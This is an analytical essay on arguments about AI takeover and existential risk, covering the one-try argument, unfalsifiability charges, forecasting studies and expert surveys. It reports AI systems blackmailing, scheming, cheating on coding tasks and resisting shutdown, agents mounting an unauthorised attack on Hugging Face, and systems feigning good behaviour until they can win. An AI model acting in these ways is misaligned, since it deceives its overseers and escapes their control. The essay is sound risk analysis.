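El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed autonomous strategic awareness in AI systems, and that measured rates of catastrophic failure were falling by orders of magnitude each year. Seven hundred agents working together on an unauthorised attack make the first claim harder to defend, at least in its broad form. His observation that no AI has tried to destroy humanity still holds, but it is much weaker evidence about steps 4 and 5 than it looks.

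### Only one try

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides the future into Before and After. Before, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing the systems' goals. After, a system that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can run experiments only Before, but their methods have to work on the first try After.

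If this is right, there is no cheap test of step 4. The decisive test is to build a system that could win and see what it does, and one of the two possible results is the catastrophe. By contrast, every laboratory that checked cold fusion hoped the claim was true, or at least had no reason to fear that it was.

As a substitute for testing an AI that could take over, researchers could make a weak AI falsely believe that it could, then train it not to. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that such tests are possible but reply that "the case that matters will not be quite the same". A system that behaves well in the test may be safe, or it may have recognized the test, and researchers would need to know the system's goals to tell which. This resembles the experimenter's regress in the dispute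 over Weber's bars.

A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the argument with the example of Mars Observer, an American probe that cost $813 million. After 330 days of flight, it lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines in weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Such a fault is hard to reproduce on the ground. The example supports the claim that first attempts fail in unforeseen ways, but it does not show that AI developers will get only one attempt, since a space agency that loses one probe can build another.

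Barnett and colleagues dispute the sharp line between Before and After. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. AI systems will pass through a similar stage, they argue, in which people can observe problems and correct them. Likewise, they argue that if people were genetically engineered for higher intelligence, many generations of moderately enhanced humans would come before any that could defeat everyone else. They also note that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found faults and patched them. Another critic, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, finds the same hidden assumption of a sharp threshold in the book's fictional story, where the AI develops its own goals in a single moment of awakening.

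Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from slow progress with an analogy to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons would respond to training. A better answer to the argument from slow progress is that iteration fixes only the faults that show up. A system that wanted power but understood that it would lose would have reason to behave until it could win, and its developers would find nothing to patch. The commenter S.K., in a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay, similarly argues that models unable to survive on their own have no reason to attempt a takeover.

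That answer depends on the intermediate systems being patient and good at judging their chances. A system that expected to be replaced by a stronger one might gamble on poor odds, and the blackmailing models did something like that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so with little prospect of lasting freedom. So some faults do appear early, which supports Barnett and colleagues. The evidence is lopsided, though, because only impatient systems get caught.

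The length of the middle period also matters. One commenter on *The Problem*, a short statement of the institute's case, thought that three years of work with near-human systems would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. Even if that estimate is right, anyone who started out nearly certain of a takeover would still see a high risk.

### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

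Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is about Yudkowsky and Soares's method. They ask for predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, and argue that a theory without any is "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about AI for years without anticipating language models, then declared each development compatible with what they had always said.

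In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cited as evidence Claude Opus 4's blackmail and scheming, the models that let a person die in Anthropic's scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, the antisemitic outbursts of xAI's Grok, a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, and chatbots that had drawn users into delusions. They said one would expect such cases if AI systems had alien drives that mostly coincided with helpfulness.

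Barnett and colleagues read the same list as evidence of human drives, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. S.K. replies that almost no ordinary person whose employer told him not to shy away from politically incorrect claims would start calling himself MechaHitler, as Grok did. S.K. also mentions GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which is hard to call human. S.K. adds that human drives would not be reassuring either, since ordinary Germans once supported the Nazis.

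The argument over "alien" and "human" matters less than it seems, because neither side said beforehand how often each kind of misbehaviour should occur if its theory was true. Both could therefore explain the list afterwards. A list that fits both theories equally well has a likelihood ratio of about one.

The same goes for good behaviour. Barnett and colleagues write that a coworker's homemade cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence. This is a fair warning against treating niceness as sinister. But people know a great deal about their coworkers, including that poisonings are rare, and they have no such record for superintelligent machines. El Louadi claims that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that one will happen. But until somebody builds a system capable of one, its absence is almost equally likely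 whether the sceptics are right or wrong.

The charge of unfalsifiability is partly right. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but it is a poor basis for near certainty, and Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain. In *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reader who accepts the demand for earlier predictions reaches roughly this conclusion. Disagreement among pessimists made the reader wary of high probabilities of doom, but did not lower the reader's estimate much. The charge also applies to the opposing prediction that people will notice and correct each problem in time, because that prediction agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about nearly everything until correction fails.

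An incident can settle little if it was likely either way. Suppose two people both think a break-in like July's had an 80% chance of happening if steps 4 and 5 are true and a 70% chance if they are not, because careless training would produce such break-ins anyway. One initially gives steps 4 and 5 a 20% chance of being true, and the incident raises her estimate to about 22%. The other, a sceptic, starts at 0.12% and moves to about 0.14%. They are now slightly further apart, though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence. It would take about 34 independent incidents of this strength to bring the sceptic to 10%.

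### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Rosenberg and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for evidence that would do better. For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the eleven concerned participants, all of them experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing in writing and on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

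An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. The sceptics' median probability of one from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public began to give AI after the release of GPT-4, a new development rather than an argument from the sceptics.

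Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The sceptics said that human extinction would require many things to go wrong, while the concerned group said that survival would require many things to go right.

The participants then proposed questions that events would answer by 2030 and estimated the risk given each answer. The table gives group medians for six of them:

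| Question, by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers revise their views of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters revise theirs | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
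| Forecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Major powers declare war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The first question was the best at bringing the two sides together. Its answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A yes would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, while a no would slightly lower the concerned group's. The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant but doesn't settle the question, which covers replication, resources and shutdown together.

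The figure is small partly because a forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, and if she expected strong evidence of danger by 2030, she would already be more worried. Forecasters in the study also considered one question at a time, so it could not measure how much several surprises together would change their estimates.

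Differences in interpretation also limit how much one answer can settle. The researchers suggest that if participants were told an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried participant would picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic would picture one that only technically met the wording of the question.

For each group, the most informative question by 2030 was whether people it respected would change their minds. The participants evidently expected that some evidence could move them, but they could not say what it would be, so they relied on others to recognise it. A physicist assessing cold fusion in 1989 could name the number of neutrons that would convince her, so she did not need to wait for colleagues to revise their views.

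The two groups were closer about the long run. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one very bad result from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected to the focus on extinction, which the commenter thought perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps and to assume that the world changes slowly, an assumption that no benchmark due by 2030 tests.

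The lack of movement in beliefs may not be unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% that no one's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Unlike the forecasters, however, those scholars could usually run an experiment together.

### What a warning would cost

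The Forecasting Research Institute also interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters to find better questions, and came away with 75. Eight superforecasters rated how much the answer to each would tell them about the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* reports that the new questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, but its answer would provide only about 6% as much information as knowing the final outcome. Superforecasters put most weight on questions about actual harm, whereas the experts preferred questions about capabilities and alignment, which researchers can study before anyone is hurt.

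The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance of one by then.

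The same panel estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert thought it unlikely, giving 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Step 1 therefore matters to these experts, and benchmarks will show within four years whether progress is slow or rapid.

Forecasters disagree about whether a smaller AI disaster should raise or lower their risk estimates. Some panellists expected one to bring protective rules before anything worse happened. In the 2023 study, the concerned group answered two differently worded questions about escalating AI disasters. Its median risk estimate rose from 23% to 37% on one question and fell from 23% to 17% on the other.

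## Have AI risk arguments been refuted, dismissed or ignored?

Scientists have warned since at least 1951 that machines might escape human control. Supporters of the AI risk argument sometimes complain that nobody has answered it, and critics sometimes reply that they answered it long ago. Whether critics had answered it depends on the period.

### Before 2014

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He didn't publish the lecture, so few people had a chance to reply. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, published a fuller argument in 1965. He wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good remarked that hardly anyone outside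 science fiction made this point.

In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Four months later the journal printed a reply by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play draughts better than he did. Samuel called his reply a refutation and argued that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it.

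Samuel addressed Wiener's argument itself, but his reply looks weaker now. After researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave hostile answers on other subjects, which they had not put in. Samuel might have said that the hostility came from human writing in the training data. That would hardly have reassured Wiener, who worried that people would put in the wrong thing by mistake.

Exchanges like this were rare. In 2009, a panel of the main American AI society considered intelligence explosions and loss of control, and reported in a few sentences that it was sceptical overall. The claim was premature in Gunther Stent's sense, and its neglect was understandable, since computers were weak and nobody could have run a useful experiment.

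### From 2014 to 2022

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in detail that AI could be dangerous in *Superintelligence* (2014), but most of the replies were short. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, collected his colleagues' objections in *Human Compatible* (2019). One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. Others were that it was too soon to worry and that people could always switch a machine off.

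The first two objections are poor arguments. The third disputes only the date. The fourth is better, but Russell answered that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. He wanted to show that the objections were weak, so his list is not a fair sample.

Some critics offered evidence or arguments. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, asked 193 distinguished AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, two-thirds said in more than 25 years and a quarter said never. Russell and Allan Dafoe objected that he had not asked whether it would be dangerous. In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the claim that AI will surpass people relies on a broad notion of intelligence, while the claim that an intelligent system could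 have any goal relies on a narrow one, skill at achieving goals. If so, the two claims cannot be combined to show that AI is dangerous. A defender can reply that narrow skill would be dangerous enough if it covered hacking, planning and persuasion.

### Since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament in September.

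After that the argument was no longer ignored, but much of the criticism appeared outside academic journals. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found plenty of scepticism in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces but hardly any scholarly work that developed it rigorously. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found only a few critical ones, and concluded that the critics seemed to publish elsewhere.

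### Replies about motives and priorities

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms, arguing that doomsday talk encouraged investment and helped technology companies avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and check its premises separately. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about doomsday. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

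They make a good case that concern about extinction did not crowd out other concerns, though they rely heavily on one blogger's analysis. Even if the editorial was right that people spent too much time discussing extinction, the risk would have been the same.

The second argument Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, from Human Frailty, is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless or malicious, so society should work on those faults and need not study AI takeovers. They reply that people may have to study takeovers to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most.

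Bareis and colleagues examined the assumptions, language and interests behind the 81 papers. Many authors defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, and many calculated probabilities that gave an appearance of precision. Almost none discussed chips, energy, money or politics, on which any future AI depends. Bareis and colleagues call such futures "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

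The criticism about consciousness is fair to those papers but does not apply to the five-step argument, which requires a system that pursues goals, whether or not it feels anything. The review also covers only papers found in a September 2024 search of two journal databases, so it misses the books, preprints and blogs in which supporters of the argument have published much of their work. Its heuristic is to check whether a writer has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. Readers should check this for both sides, but a writer's interests cannot show whether a claim is true. Uuk, for example, works for the Future of Life Institute, and in his paper he finds the sceptics' arguments inadequate.

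### Replies to the argument itself

The third argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, Checkpoints for Intervention, does address the conclusion. According to this argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI: they could decline to build it, keep control of its power supply and its access to weapons, or switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from malicious users.

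Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence would fail, because such a system could hack, persuade and copy itself. This is partly true by definition, since they assume a system better than people at nearly everything. A sceptic could accept that definition and still doubt that intelligence is enough to gain control of factories and power stations. The paper's objection to the earlier checkpoint, at which developers decide not to build a dangerous system, is stronger. Developers would have to recognise the danger and all agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

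The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. According to Bareis and colleagues, his reasons are that research productivity is falling, that hardware is improving more slowly, and that chips will eventually reach physical limits. Progress in machine intelligence should then slow well before machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice. AI scores have risen quickly since he wrote, but that does not show that AI can keep accelerating its own progress. If he is right, the fastest takeover scenario fails, but a slower one remains possible, because a system could be dangerous without so large a lead over people.

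The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms have to reorganise and safety rules slow them down. They also argued that nobody will give a system control of anything important until it has proved reliable in lesser work. This replies directly to the last two steps. But a system that behaves well only until it can win would pass every trial, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait for anyone to grant them access.

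*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines informal and formal versions of the claim that advanced AI would resist being switched off, and whether they support fears of a catastrophe. According to the paper, a clearer account of the problem may pose a difficulty for traditional arguments for existential risk, and some of the proposed technical fixes carry a high "safety tax", a loss of capability in exchange for safety.

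The most detailed exchange began with a paper by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They listed four ways in which humanity might survive: AI progress stalls, people ban it, powerful systems share human values, or people can detect and disable those that don't. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that all four fail:

risk = chance the first fails × chance the second fails × chance the third fails × chance the fourth fails

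Each route's chance of working is its chance given that the earlier routes have failed. The risk is about 6% if every route has a 50% chance of working, and about 66% if every route has a 10% chance.

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published four sets of criticisms. Rory Svarc argued that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries with conflicting goals mostly don't destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that countries deter one another because they are comparably strong, and that people might be unable to deter a far stronger AI. They also conceded that the usual argument for why nearly any AI would seek power may not work if nothing is known about the AI's goals.

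Leonard Dung proposed a fifth route, in which well-behaved AI systems restrain the others. If it had an even chance of working, it would halve the 6% estimate to 3%. Dung concluded that the method gives only an upper limit, because other routes may be missing too. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that much was missing. They compared their list to a host's list of reasons a guest might skip a party, which can be fairly complete. The comparison is weak because nobody has the experience with superintelligence that hosts have with absent guests.

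This exchange was about the argument, and it changed some estimates but settled none. Dung has argued elsewhere that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, so he is not a sceptic about the conclusion. Critics have tried to refute the argument, and some have weakened parts of it, but none has shown that a step is false.

The lack of a refutation only weakly supports the argument. Suppose that a false argument of this kind has a one in ten chance of being conclusively refuted within three years, because there is no easy test of its last steps. Three years without a refutation then gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, in the argument's favor.

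### What AI researchers have heard

Critics can only refute an argument they know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The table gives the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

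| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |

Instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, is central to the AI risk argument. Only 21% of respondents to Field's survey said they knew it well or fairly well. The figure among AI researchers is probably lower, because people interested in safety are more likely to answer such a survey, and Field also sent it to members of a safety fellowship.

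However, the survey asked about terms, and people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. While 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control, fewer than half as many knew the term for this idea well. The table also shows that 43% were barely familiar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in their own field.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry read more about safety.

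Part of Field's survey tested whether ignorance was the main cause of scepticism. People gave their opinions before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings and one was an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main cause, a warning should have had some effect. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large change.

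Most AI researchers do not dismiss the risk when asked to estimate it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The 1,321 who answered one question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, reports that three versions of the question gave medians of 5% or 10%, so the wording made little difference. The 5% figure is about 40 times the sceptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

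Audiences that choose to attend an event give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event before the speakers began.

Surveys with a lower threshold for catastrophe also produce alarming numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A series of cyberattacks could cause $100 billion in losses without threatening anyone's survival.

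### Big bang, low bar

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argued that commentators who dismissed AI risk had forgotten that even a small probability can matter when the harm is enormous. Huw Price, the philosopher who had already described cold fusion's reputation trap, used the *Nature* editorial as his main example. He thought the editors did not need to show that AI would be safe, but that anyone who tells the public to ignore a possible catastrophe should first ask how improbable it must be before ignoring it is reasonable.

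Price compared two engineering standards to suggest how much risk to the whole species might be acceptable. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers Richard Feynman questioned after the Challenger disaster put the real chance at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price took 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper limit.

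Hardly any sceptic claims to be that sure. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave 0.12% by 2100, which is 12,000 times Price's limit. On Price's principle, even a probability that low was a reason to study the risk. He does not claim that the warnings are correct, but his principle puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss them, and he adds that the editors cannot have had the expertise to meet it.

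Critics usually reply that this reasoning can justify anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has himself long warned about AI risk, named the problem Pascal's mugging. In his example, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. With Price's figures, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and at $10 million per life, removing that risk would be worth up to $8 billion. A hundred people with invented doomsdays could therefore claim $800 billion, since nobody can show that every one of their stories is less likely than 1 in 10 million.

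The objection defeats a policy of spending resources on every frightening story, but it is weaker against Price's request that people take the possibility seriously before they dismiss it. For example, Frank Donahoe's critics took his warning about polywater and the oceans seriously enough to answer it within weeks, with an argument that needed no apparatus.

AI researchers typically give 5%, which is not a tiny probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on such numbers, because forecasters have no record of similar events to learn from and no tested theory to calculate with. This is a serious objection to the precision of the estimates, but it applies equally to estimates close to zero, and Price's argument requires only that nobody can justify an estimate that low.

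Price treats wrongly dismissing a risk as the serious mistake, but stopping a useful technology can also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines. Very weak evidence can therefore be enough to justify studying a risk but not banning a technology. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh pointed out, in her reply to Cappelen and colleagues, that if the danger builds up gradually, no single year of AI development raises it enough to trigger a precautionary rule. They answered that each year also makes AI harder to remove from the economy, and that a careful planner would count this as part of the year's risk.

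### Autumn 2026

In September 2026 a safety researcher leaving Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Chivers (2026) reported that leading figures had backed the warning (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One was Paul Christiano, who devised the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

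In September, Christiano put that risk at 15% over three years. In November he put it at roughly even odds if laboratories build as fast as they can, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). The second figure assumes that nobody intervenes, so he may not have changed his mind. On 11 November Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, called Christiano's warning terrifying and said he would pass it on to a group of government leaders that Friday. La Nouvelle Tribune noted that the estimate is subjective.

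Some heads of AI companies have themselves warned about AI while continuing to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would go on without him. In mid-November, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed a protest at Anthropic on the day the company went public, and lawsuits that aimed to make AI companies stop.

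Sceptics remain, but fewer of the experts who answer surveys dismiss AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI advanced rapidly up to 2030. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

### What drew the attention

The standing of the people who made the arguments cannot explain when the arguments gained attention. Turing and Wiener were among the most eminent mathematicians of their day, and much of the field had learned from Russell's textbook, yet most of their colleagues moved on. Experiments do not explain the timing either, because researchers published the best-known tests of deception and unintended goals from December 2024 onwards, more than eighteen months after the open letters.

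Rising capability fits much better. The first letter came eight days after GPT-4, and ChatGPT had made the subject vivid to the public a few months earlier. Rising capability also weakened the objection that researchers had used most readily, that the danger was too far off to matter. Even so, 42% of Field's respondents still agreed that AI able to outperform humans was too distant to be worth worrying about.

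The warnings of autumn 2026 are harder to explain, because they followed both the break-in at Hugging Face and several months of rapid progress. Having eminent people give the warnings probably helped in both years, because it gave journalists someone to quote and made the subject respectable. A warning from Hinton reaches ministers when a graduate student's would not.

Rising capability is evidence mainly for step 1, though. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought that step very likely, so more of the same progress gives them little reason to change their minds about the other steps.
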